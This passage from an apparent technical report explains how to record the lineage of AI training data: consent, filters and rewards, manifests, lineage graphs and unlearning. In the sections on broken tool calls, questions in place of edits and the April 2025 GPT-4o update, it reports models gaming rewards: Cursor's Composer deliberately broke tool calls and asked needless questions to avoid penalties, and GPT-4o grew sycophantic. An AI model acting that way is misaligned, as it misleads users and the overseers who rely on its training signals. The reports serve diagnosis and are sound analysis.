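The simplest failure happens when a company tries to protect privacy by stripping names, account numbers and session codes from transcripts before passing them to the training team. If it keeps no other link to the sessions, nobody can trace an example to its source, and the company can't remove the examples of a user who withdraws permission. It can avoid this by giving each example a random code and restricting access to the table that links codes to sessions, but as long as the table exists, the company can still identify the user. A user's right to erasure can then conflict with a log that is supposed to be permanent.

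Copies are harder to control. For example, an analyst might export 50,000 transcripts to a spreadsheet for a labelling contractor, who returns the labels in a new file with new row numbers. Unless someone included the session codes, the labelled examples have no record of which transcripts they came from. Meta initially asked the owners of each system to report their own lineage. Progress was slow, so it built the recording into shared libraries, but a spreadsheet on a contractor's laptop doesn't use those libraries. Hashes can help identify exact copies, but changing one character changes the hash.

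In a shared workspace, several people with different settings may contribute to one session. Suppose Ana allows training and Ben refuses. If the record copies only the setting of whoever opened the session, Ben's messages enter training whenever Ana opens it. The record should hold a setting for each contribution. Removing only Ben's messages may not be enough, because the assistant's replies can repeat what he wrote. The safe rule is to exclude the whole session if anyone refuses, but this can discard a lot of data. If 20% of users refuse and people form groups regardless of their settings, only 0.8³, or about 51%, of three-person sessions remain usable.

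An agent helping a user who has agreed to training might open a colleague's email, a customer's database or a web article. The user can give permission for their own words, but usually not for other people's. The record should therefore list the source and permission for each piece of outside content separately. It must also allow "unknown" as an entry, because otherwise software is likely to fill the gap with the user's permission.

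### China's authorisation records

California's disclosure law requires a summary of training data, so a company can comply without a record for each conversation. A Chinese national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), comes closer to requiring one. SAMR, China's market regulator, issued it in 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. Under the standard, when a company uses user input as training data, "there should be records of user authorization" (English translation). Users must also have a convenient way to turn off this use, such as an option within four clicks of the main screen.

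Under the standard's suggested assessment method, an assessor randomly selects at least 10% of the user inputs in the training data, or at least 1,000 items, and looks for authorisation records. The service fails that part of the assessment if even one selected item lacks a record, so the company needs to be able to trace each training item to its authorisation. The assessment checks only that the records exist, and testing whether they are true requires a more demanding audit.

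It is less clear how binding the requirement is. In translation, the final text has "should" where two earlier versions have "must": the technical document TC260-003 of February 2024, as reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and the draft national standard, also in AGORA's collection. The change could come from the drafters or the translators. A catalogue lists the standard as "recommended", under the slightly different English title *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025). But the standard is meant to support the filing and registration of AI services that can influence public opinion, so providers of those services may have little choice but to follow it. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the translation, is unsure how enforceable the stricter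 measures are, given the competition among Chinese AI companies.

A companion standard may go further. Its draft, SAMR's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), would require companies to record the service that each user's data came from and the user's identification number and authorisation. Every sample would carry the service name and identification number, and AI-generated samples would also carry the model version and time of acquisition. The final version, SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), took effect on the same day as the basic requirements and may differ from the draft.

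For the rejected edit, the draft would require a record of the product, the permission, the model version and the time, but not the region, the terms in force or the tools called. It would also attach the user's ID number to the sample. That makes the user's examples easy to find, but exposes the user's identity to everyone who handles the training data. Labeling the sample with a random session code, and keeping the link between codes and users in a restricted table, would avoid this exposure.

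## Recording which filter or reward admitted an example

The lineage record includes an origin record, which shows where an example came from, and an admission record, which shows how it got into training. The admission record lists the rules the example passed, what each rule measured, and the reward and weight the example received. The company should write it while the rules are running, because engineers often replace filters and reward formulas, and once an old version is gone, nobody can work out what score it gave.

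### From a logged session to a gradient step

In the invented coding assistant, seven rules determine whether a logged session is used in a gradient step, which is a single adjustment of the model's weights. This is the admission record for Tuesday's rejected edit.

| Rule and version | Score or fact | Threshold | Decision | Rule approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility, 3 | User's setting: training allowed | Must be "allowed" | Keep | Privacy lawyer |
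| Safety (password filter), 6 | No passwords found | None permitted | Keep | Security lead |
| Quality classifier, 9 | 0.62 | At least 0.50 | Keep | Data lead |
| Deduplication, 2 | 0.31 similarity to nearest match | Below 0.80 | Keep | Data lead |
| Reward, 17 | User clicked "reject" | None | −0.25 | Research lead |
| Sampling, 4 | Random draw | 50% chance | Keep | Research lead |
| Weighting, 5 | Common programming language | None | Weight of 1 | Research lead |

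The cycle starts with 1,000,000 candidates. Eligibility removes 300,000 of them, the password filter removes 20,000 that it can't clean, the quality classifier removes 180,000, and deduplication removes 100,000. Sampling then takes half of the remaining 400,000.

Keeping the scores is useful because thresholds change. *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (2026), a survey of data methods, describes quality filters that give each item a 0 or a 1. If the company stored only the 1, it couldn't tell a narrow pass from a comfortable one. The stored score of 0.62 lets engineers see, without rerunning the classifier, that a threshold of 0.65 would have excluded the edit. *Data-Juicer* (2023), a data-processing system, computes its statistics separately from the decision to keep or drop an item, so they can cover the whole dataset, including the dropped items.

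The deduplication entry for a discarded copy should name the copy the company kept. If thirty users paste the same error message, the company might keep one copy and discard the other twenty-nine. If the user who pasted the kept copy later withdraws permission, the company needs those entries to find a replacement.

Sampling can greatly change a dataset's proportions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict when its chatbot's users would give a response a heart, or "Love Reaction". Only about 0.1% of responses got one, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. Someone who had the training set but not the sampling rule would think hearts were a hundred times as common as they were.

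Reward rules contain thresholds of their own. If RLinf's autocomplete software waited 20 seconds for the Tab key instead of 10, some of its rejections would become acceptances. A reward can also have many parts. For Composer 2's training in simulated sessions, Cursor rewarded coding style and communication as well as good solutions, penalised the model for leaving to-do items unfinished, and added a penalty for effort:

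C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

Here *x* is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, while *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. If *k* is 1 and *q* is 0.5, the penalty is 2(√(1 + x) − 1). Raising *x* from 0 to 3 adds 2 points to the penalty, but going from 12 to 15 adds only about 0.8, so extra effort is penalized less on a task that already needs a lot of it. If the log holds only the final reward, an investigator can't tell a wrong solution from a correct one that took too long. The log needs to include each component, its weight and the formula's settings.

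The record also needs to identify which parts of the transcript the reward applied to. Cursor applied the final reward to everything the model wrote in a session, including summaries of its own progress. *ClawGym II* (2026), a paper on training agents inside existing software, leaves out transcripts from subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) because the final reward may not reflect the subagents' contributions.

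It is enough to name the person who approved a rule once per rule version, in a log entry that each example's row can refer to. Ojewale and colleagues propose separate log entries for approvals, for waivers of normal controls, and for formal statements such as "this data is licensed". Each entry names the person responsible and gives the reason, the scope and any conditions. If a script adjusts the quality threshold every cycle to keep batches the same size, the entry should give the script's version and name whoever approved the script.

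*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, already does much of this. Each step that handles a sample adds an entry with the step's name and version, the time, a hash of the settings, and free-form notes. Later steps may not alter that entry. A step that drops a sample must return it with a reason, such as "hallucination_contract_failed:0.42", and the developers treat a silent drop as a bug. The entries have no dedicated field for approval, but a company could record approval in the notes.

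### Broken tool calls

Rejected examples also need entries in the lineage record, because a model can learn to get its own examples rejected. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's Composer model did this with tool calls, which are commands in a fixed format, such as a request to read a file. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call, meaning one that didn't work because of a formatting error. This filter looks like ordinary cleaning, and Composer learned to emit a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it would then never receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls as negative examples.

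Jain's simplified rewards for Tab illustrate the incentive, although Composer's actual rewards are different. An attempt with a 10% chance of success earns 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 on average. A discarded broken call has no effect on the weights, just like a reward of 0, so it does better than the attempt. Training made genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely, and since the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, other responses became more likely. Broken calls could therefore spread without being rewarded directly, and no negative reward made them less likely again.

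Jackson and colleagues don't say how Cursor noticed the problem. The training data couldn't have revealed it, because the filter had removed every broken call, but a log of rejections could have. Suppose the invented company uses the same filter, and 100,000 of its million candidates in each cycle are hard tasks.

| Rejected for a broken tool call (invented) | Checkpoint 400 | Checkpoint 420 |
|---|---|---|
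| Easy tasks | 9,000 (1%) | 9,000 (1%) |
| Hard tasks | 2,000 (2%) | 12,000 (12%) |
| All tasks | 11,000 (1.1%) | 21,000 (2.1%) |

The overall rate rises by one percentage point, but the rate for hard tasks rises sixfold. An engineer who saw only the overall rate might blame a faulty tool, though that would probably affect easy tasks too. Sampling still fills the batch with 200,000 examples, so the number of admitted examples looks normal. To compare rates by difficulty, engineers need the reason for each rejection, the checkpoint, and a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as the number of files involved.

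Other developers use similar filters. *VeriGraph* (2026), a paper on data-analysis agents, gives no training weight to sessions without a successful tool call, to keep the model from imitating its own malformed output early in training. The aim is sensible, but the rule has the same loophole in principle.

It isn't always better to penalise bad sessions than to discard them. Researchers have tested both approaches on sessions that hit the maximum length before the model finishes:

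- *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that discarding more of these responses made output length grow faster. Discarding 30% of them had about the same effect on growth as discarding them all.
- *AgentOmnia* (2026) also warns that discarding can favour longer responses, and penalises cut-off sessions that fail basic checks, such as one for repeated tool calls.
- In *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trained web-research agents, penalising unfinished sessions instead of discarding them lowered the score on one web-browsing test from 0.474 to 0.432.
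- *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that the better choice depended on the stage of training. Discarding helped to stabilise training at some stages, but penalising worked better once the limit reached 32,000 tokens.

In small tests, Cursor saw no benefit from discarding these sessions, so it kept them when it trained Composer 2. Since the results differ this much, a company has to know what it discarded to check its own choice.

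The log also has to give a specific reason for each rejection. AgentOmnia discards sessions corrupted by a server failure or a scoring timeout, for which the model should not be penalised. If the log records only "discarded", these sessions can't be distinguished from those rejected because the model itself produced broken calls. A filter can remove useful failures too. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through text commands, notes that models learn to diagnose problems from failed installations and dead ends, which a company loses if it keeps only successful sessions.

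The company can log a rejection without keeping the conversation. For the 300,000 candidates that fail the eligibility rule, it should store the reason but not the text, since those users refused training. For the other rejections, it could keep all scores and reasons, and the full text of a small random sample.

### Questions in place of edits

Composer avoided penalties for risky edits by asking clarifying questions. This was a different kind of fault because the examples could pass every filter. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized further questions, however many it asked. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not intervened. Cursor caught the problem while monitoring that rate.

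Tab's reward is designed to encourage similar caution. Caution is useful in autocomplete, but a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug usually wants an edit.

A log of rejections would probably have shown nothing unusual here, because Cursor doesn't mention any filter that removed these examples. The evidence would have been in the reward entries, if they listed each component separately. From one checkpoint to the next, more and more of them would have contained "edit reward: none, no edit made". If the log had stored a plain 0, these examples would have looked the same as those in which a bonus and a penalty cancelled out.

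Cursor's simple count of edits was enough to show that something was wrong, so a detailed log wouldn't have added much at that stage. The log would have helped engineers diagnose the problem, because they could have pulled the sessions that had a question but no edit, then checked how many of the requests were really ambiguous.

### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

OpenAI's sycophantic update was a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI builds such updates. The company fine-tunes a model on good responses, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. Teams test many adjustments independently and then combine them into one model.

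Besides the new reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the April update changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, which probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger. OpenAI also saw the model's memory of a user make the sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

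OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared tests before release, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called that decision "the wrong call".

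The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended and, late that night, changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a fuller account of the decision, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI employees called the new version HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH was too eager to validate users, and employees set up a chat channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI put the performance metrics first and launched it. Teams later examined what had gone into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

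This explanation may be too simple. OpenAI itself said that several changes may have contributed. It rolled back to a March version called GG, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, as too sycophantic. If GG was already too sycophantic, the reward that OpenAI added in April can't be the whole cause.

Different records would answer different questions about the update.

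| Question | Where the answer would be |
|---|---|
| Which responses got a thumbs-up, and how much did it add to their reward? | Admission records of individual examples |
| When did the new reward start, what was its weight, and how much influence did the primary signal lose? | A dated record of all the reward weights |
| What did the testers object to, and who decided to launch anyway? | A record of the launch decision |
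| Which change caused the sycophancy? | None of these; OpenAI would have to train versions without each change and compare them |

The example-level log could have given a warning if someone had used it to compare how often users liked flattering and blunt answers. But each entry would have looked fine by itself, since it would show that a user liked an answer and that its reward went up. The loss of influence would appear only in the weights, which apply to every example. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another.

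OpenAI's promises after the rollback were mostly about how it weighs feedback and approves launches. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to explicitly approve model behaviour before each launch and to let testers' doubts block a release even when the metrics look good.

### How a weight changes the winner

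Changes that look harmless separately can be harmful together, as an invented example shows. A user asks the coding assistant whether a function is correct, and it isn't. Answer A points out the bug, while answer B praises the code. A quality signal scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.5. A second signal, which predicts thumbs-up clicks, scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.8. The reward is a weighted sum of the two signals, with weights of 0.7 for quality and 0.3 for clicks. A's reward is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, and B's is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59.

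One team then proposes raising the weight on clicks. Another proposes a bonus of 0.05 for answers that mention something from the user's earlier sessions, as B does.

| Weights (quality / clicks) and bonus | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3, no bonus | 0.72 | 0.59 | A |
| 0.6 / 0.4, no bonus | 0.66 | 0.62 | A |
| 0.7 / 0.3, with bonus | 0.72 | 0.64 | A |
| 0.6 / 0.4, with bonus | 0.66 | 0.67 | B |
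| 0.5 / 0.5, no bonus | 0.60 | 0.65 | B |

Each team tests its change and finds that the honest answer still scores higher. When the company combines the changes, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.01. Without the bonus, the flattering answer moves ahead once the weight on clicks passes 4/9, or about 0.44. The quality and click scores never change, so an investigator who has those scores but not the weights can't explain why the assistant began to favour the flattering answer.

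Han and colleagues published real reward weights and their effects. They trained three versions of a Llama model, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and varied only the weight on predicted hearts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every turn, even when the user hadn't finished. Its helpfulness score also fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the middle version. The likely reason for the goodbyes was in the reward model's training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often gave one at the end of a conversation. The researchers needed the individual examples and their labels to find this pattern, and the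 three versions to show that the weight was responsible. OpenAI hasn't described having comparable versions for its combined update.

The paper also describes a filter that the researchers tried and dropped. Users rarely gave hearts to refusals, so the reward model penalised refusals even when they were right. Applying a safety filter to the reward model's training data helped only slightly, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward instead. A company should log decisions like this one, or an investigator may later assume that nobody considered a filter.

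### Scores without reasons

A learned reward model produces a score without an explanation. The log may correctly record that version 8 gave an answer 0.71, but nobody can tell from this whether the answer scored well because it was accurate, polite or long. Length can matter a lot. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.488 between a standard reward model's scores and response length, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

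Reward models can also give the same answer substantially different scores, even when their training objectives are similar. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports this for ten open models, which scored every possible one-token answer to questions about values. The wording of the question also affected the results. A score therefore means little unless the log identifies the exact reward model that gave it.

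Some reward models score several named qualities separately. Other research tries to explain a finished model's scores, as *RewardExplainer* (2026) does by learning from how changes to a response affect its score. Separate scores are worth storing when a company has them. An explanation produced afterwards is another model's estimate, and the log should label it as one. The old reward model is also worth keeping, so that investigators can shorten an answer or remove its compliments and see how the score changes.

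A rule can be bad even when its record is complete and well explained. Cursor's filter for invalid tool calls did what its engineers intended, and an auditor who checked each entry against the rule would have found no errors. An approval entry would be more useful if it included a prediction as well as a reason. At the invented company, the approver might have predicted that the filter would remove about 1% of candidates on both easy and hard tasks. By checkpoint 420, a 12% rejection rate on hard tasks would have shown that the prediction was wrong.

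## Recording which model version used an example

Origin and admission records cover an example until the company selects it for training. The rest of the lineage record shows which training runs used the example and which checkpoints those runs produced. To keep this part of the record, the company needs a list of what went into each run and a graph that connects the runs.

### The training manifest

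A training manifest lists exactly which examples went into a run, in which order and with which settings. This is the manifest for the run that produced checkpoint 412 of the invented coding assistant.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | R1 |
| Starting checkpoint | 411, with optimizer state |
| Examples | 200,000 identifiers, in order of use |
| Grouping | 100 steps of 2,000 examples |
| Passes through the data | 1 |
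| Learning rate | One value for each step |
| Training code | Version 58, with the versions of its libraries |
| Random seed | 70413 |
| Result | Checkpoint 412, with a hash of its weights |

The rejected edit is number 73,118 on the list, so the run used it in step 37. Its position matters because each step calculates its adjustment from the weights the previous step produced. If the run had gone through the data twice, the list would need two entries for each example. The random seed is a number that fixes the run's random choices, such as how it shuffles the data. The optimizer, the software that turns gradients into weight changes, usually keeps running averages of earlier gradients. If those averages differ, two runs can diverge even when they start from identical weights.

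*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a working system that keeps a manifest much like this one. Training software usually processes examples in small groups called microbatches, and the system writes a 32-byte record for each group. The record holds the seed, the learning rate, the step number, the group's size, a marker for the end of a step and a checksum for detecting damage. It also holds a short tag that must match the ordered list of example identifiers, which the system stores in a separate file.

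The software should write the list as the run reads the examples, because a list made beforehand records only the plan. Suppose a machine fails after step 60 and engineers restart from a copy saved after step 50. If the data loader continues from step 61, the 20,000 examples in steps 51 to 60 will not affect checkpoint 412, even though the plan lists them.

### Backward and forward queries

A lineage graph connects datasets, runs and checkpoints. Suppose the company makes two more models after checkpoint 412. One is the next checkpoint in the loop, and the other is Mini 1, a small, cheap model trained to imitate checkpoint 412.

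| Run | Started from | Trained on | Produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Checkpoint 411 | 200,000 examples, including the rejected edit | Checkpoint 412 |
| R2 | Checkpoint 412 | 200,000 new examples, with responses by checkpoint 412 | Checkpoint 413 |
| R3 | A small base model | 50,000 highly rated responses by checkpoint 412 | Mini 1 |

A backward query starts from a model and finds the data used to train it. If an engineer notices that checkpoint 413 tampers with tests, they can follow the graph from that checkpoint to training run R2, which used 200,000 examples and started from checkpoint 412. They can then follow it from checkpoint 412 to run R1 and another 200,000 examples, and so on back to the base model.

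A forward query starts from an example and finds every model that descends from it. For the rejected edit, it works like this:

1. Search the manifests for the edit's identifier. Only R1 lists it.
2. Look up what R1 produced, which is checkpoint 412.
3. Find the runs that started from checkpoint 412. R2 did, so add checkpoint 413.
4. Use the origin records to find the examples that checkpoint 412 wrote, then find the runs that trained on them. R2 and R3 both did, so add Mini 1.
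5. Repeat from checkpoint 413 and Mini 1 until no new models appear.

R3 trained Mini 1 to reproduce what checkpoint 412 wrote, but Mini 1 has none of that checkpoint's weights, and R3's manifest doesn't list the rejected edit. A search that followed only the weights would miss Mini 1. The graph should label each link as "started from", "trained on" or "written by", so that an investigator can choose which ones to follow. An engineer tracing unwanted behavior would want to follow all of them, but a lawyer might argue that a duty to delete models doesn't extend to a model that was only trained to imitate another's responses.

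On a five-hour cycle, the main line gains 144 checkpoints in 30 days. Every checkpoint after 412 inherits from it, so finding these doesn't require a graph. The graph is more useful for branches, such as small models, customised versions, and lines that end when the company rolls back to an older checkpoint. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) add in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that companies often convert a checkpoint into a compressed version for everyday use and call both by the same name. They also want the graph to include policy decisions, such as the test score a checkpoint needed for release, because a different threshold could have led to a different model being used in the product.

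### Lineage graphs at Google and in Shenzhen

Companies were recording graphs like this before chatbots became common. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) studied 3,000 pipelines at Google that had trained more than 450,000 models over four months, for products such as advertising and video recommendations. Google's software automatically recorded each time a program ran and each artifact the program read or wrote, for a total of 7.7 million executions and 20 million artifacts.

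The pipelines updated their models seven times a day on average, and 1.12% of the pipelines did so more than 100 times a day. A five-hour cycle is therefore not unusually fast for machine learning as a whole, and automatic recording has worked for faster ones. Only about one in four retrained models went into use, so a graph limited to released models would have left out most of them.

Google's graphs recorded data in "spans", such as one day of users' interactions with a video service. A model might train on the last two days of data, and the next model on an overlapping window. Like Meta's lineage system, the graphs could connect a whole day's data to a model, but couldn't by themselves trace a single interaction.

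*SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute adapted DeepSeek's V4 models to mathematical planning problems. The pipeline has five stages: further pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, conversion of the weights to a standard format, deployment and evaluation. Each stage writes a manifest beside its output and puts a copy in a central registry of plain files. If someone moves the weights to another team, the manifest goes with them.

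The registry also assigns each link a grade. A link is "exact_manifest" if a stage read the manifest of the stage before it. It is "path_match" if the folder from which fine-tuning loaded its starting checkpoint is the folder where pretraining saved one. If there isn't enough information, the link is "missing". These grades are useful because a path match can be wrong, for example if a later run overwrote the folder, which a hash of the weights would detect.

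Li and colleagues identify a model by its manifest instead of its name on the server, because engineers can put new weights under an old name. Tracing is weaker for evaluation because the test software accepts a deployment manifest but doesn't require one, and without it nobody can automatically trace a score to particular weights. The system connects runs, weights and scores, so a company would have to add the ordered list of examples to follow a single conversation.

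### Why nobody can rebuild a manifest later

The Shenzhen registry accepts old runs if their configuration files and checkpoint folders still exist. This can restore links between runs, but not details that nobody saved.

An investigator can often rebuild an ordinary program from its source code and check whether the result is identical. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this doesn't work for trained models because training isn't deterministic, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines give different weights. One cause is rounding. On a typical computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The chips that train models add up many values in an order that can vary between runs, and the tiny differences grow over millions of steps. An investigator who guessed the right data and retrained the model would still get different weights, and couldn't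 tell from the mismatch whether the guess was wrong. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that the record made at the time of training is the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced.

Training can be deterministic under strict conditions. Abdullah X fixed the software, the hardware and every random choice, trained on a single chip, and reproduced a model with 2.8 billion parameters down to the last bit. But that worked because the system had recorded the order, seeds and learning rates during the original run. Without the order, determinism would be little help, since even ten examples can come in 3,628,800 different orders. (Whether a manifest made at the time is true is a separate problem, and replay is one way to test it.)

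Missing "written by" links are also hard to recover from the text. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier to tell which of seven models wrote a passage about financial risk. It was right 98.7% of the time on the original passages, 53.1% after another model paraphrased them, and 29.0% after a rewrite in a different style. Guessing would give about 14%. Companies should therefore record the generating model before they rewrite a transcript.

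### OpenAI's goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes in detail how OpenAI traced a model's habit to its training. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to check for those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look especially alarming at the time.

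The increase with GPT-5.4 was bigger, and a second analysis found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To see whether training had widened it, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same tasks that didn't. The reward that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, it tended to score the responses that mentioned the creatures higher.

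This still didn't explain why goblins appeared for users who hadn't chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked mentions over the course of training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common, some of the resulting responses became data for supervised fine-tuning, and the model then used the words even more readily. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

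OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

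The case shows why tracing is valuable, but the reward at fault came from OpenAI's own personality training, not from users' conversations or clicks.

OpenAI in effect ran both queries, tracing a habit back to a reward and then going forward to the data of a model already in training. A word search was enough for the forward query because "goblin" is rare and distinctive, but it wouldn't find flattery or a trait that had spread through subliminal learning. If each response's record listed the rewards that had scored it, engineers could find every response the Nerdy reward had favoured, whatever its wording, and every run that had trained on one. They might also have found the problem in GPT-5.5's data sooner, though only after someone had identified the reward. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the increase came from reusing responses or describe a model trained without the reused responses,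 so it's unclear how much that part of the loop mattered.

### Deleting an example from a model

Suppose the user who rejected the edit withdraws permission on Friday. The company can delete the transcript, but the forward query shows that checkpoints 412 and 413 and Mini 1 all descend from it. A company under an order to delete every model trained on certain data would need the same list.

Cesarano and Monperrus describe a case in which nobody could produce a record of which models had been trained on a dataset. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The report recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software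 connected the dataset to the models derived from it.

Once a company has the list, the surest way to remove an example's effect is to train again without it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that come close to the same result. If *D* is the training data and *F* is the part to forget, their condition is

Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Here Θ′ is the model after unlearning, and Θ_R is a model trained from scratch on *D* without *F*. L is the range of models that could result from the randomness of training, Dist measures how far apart two such ranges are, and τ is the largest difference allowed. A company can't meet this condition unless it knows exactly which examples are in *F*.

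SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) is an early method for reducing the computation needed for retraining. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) proposed splitting the data into separate parts, called shards, and training a separate model on each. Each model receives its shard in slices, and the company saves the weights before adding each new slice. The company then combines the models' answers. As *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) explains, when the company receives a deletion request, it finds the shard and slice that hold the data and retrains only that shard's model, starting from the weights it saved before adding that slice.

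With ten shards, one withdrawal leaves nine models untouched, but twenty random withdrawals would leave only about one untouched on average. SISA also doesn't suit a loop like Composer's, where every batch updates the same set of weights. Newer exact methods keep different people's data in separate small components or prompts attached to a shared model, so the company can replace one without changing the rest.

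Abdullah X's system removes withdrawn examples from a trained model by replaying part of the training run. It loads the last checkpoint saved before the run first used a withdrawn example, then repeats the remaining steps with the same order, seeds and learning rates. A dummy example with zero weight takes the withdrawn example's place, so the company can erase the text and keep only the identifier. When X removed a random 5% of the examples from the run that trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the replay exactly matched a separate run that had left out the same examples.

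Replay can take nearly as long as the original run. If *k* withdrawn examples are at random positions, the earliest is on average 1/(*k* + 1) of the way through. Replay can therefore skip half the run on average when one example is withdrawn, but only 1% when 99 are.

Replay can't remove the influence that an example has through a feedback loop. Suppose the invented company replays R1 without the rejected edit, and then replays R2 with its recorded examples. The old checkpoint 412 generated the responses in R2, so the new checkpoint 413 will still learn from the outputs of a model trained on the edit. The effect is probably negligible for one example in 200,000, but it could be considerable if the company were removing thousands of examples with a faulty reward.

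Much current work on "unlearning" in language models has a weaker aim. Yoon and colleagues point out that many methods make a model less likely to produce certain text, or train it to refuse certain questions, and that common tests count this as success. The supposedly forgotten information can return after a little more fine-tuning, or after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Skills are harder to test for than facts. A model that trained on unauthorised solutions to maths problems might refuse those problems and still be better at maths from having trained on the solutions. Coding sessions mostly teach skills, so a company that only stops its model from repeating a withdrawn session has probably removed little of what the model learned from it.

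### Use and influence

A manifest shows that an example entered an update, but not that it changed the model's behaviour. Under Jain's simplified reward scheme for Cursor's autocomplete, for example, an example with a reward of 0 can be on the manifest and contribute nothing. Other examples change the weights, but thousands of similar ones would have had the same effect without them.

An example's influence is the difference it makes to the result, often defined as ℓ(θ′) − ℓ(θ). Here ℓ is the model's loss (its error on a chosen test), θ is the final weights of the actual run, and θ′ is the final weights the run would have produced if one step had left the example out. Measuring this directly for all 200,000 examples in a batch would take 200,000 replays of the run, so data attribution methods estimate it instead.

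Some methods follow the training run step by step and calculate how a small change at one step would affect later ones. These methods need the order of the examples and the learning rates, which Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, take from the training log. They found that existing methods assumed a simpler optimizer than the one most developers use. For a fine-tuned Llama model with about a billion parameters, correcting this raised the correlation between the estimated and true effects of removing examples from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67, depending on the learning rate.

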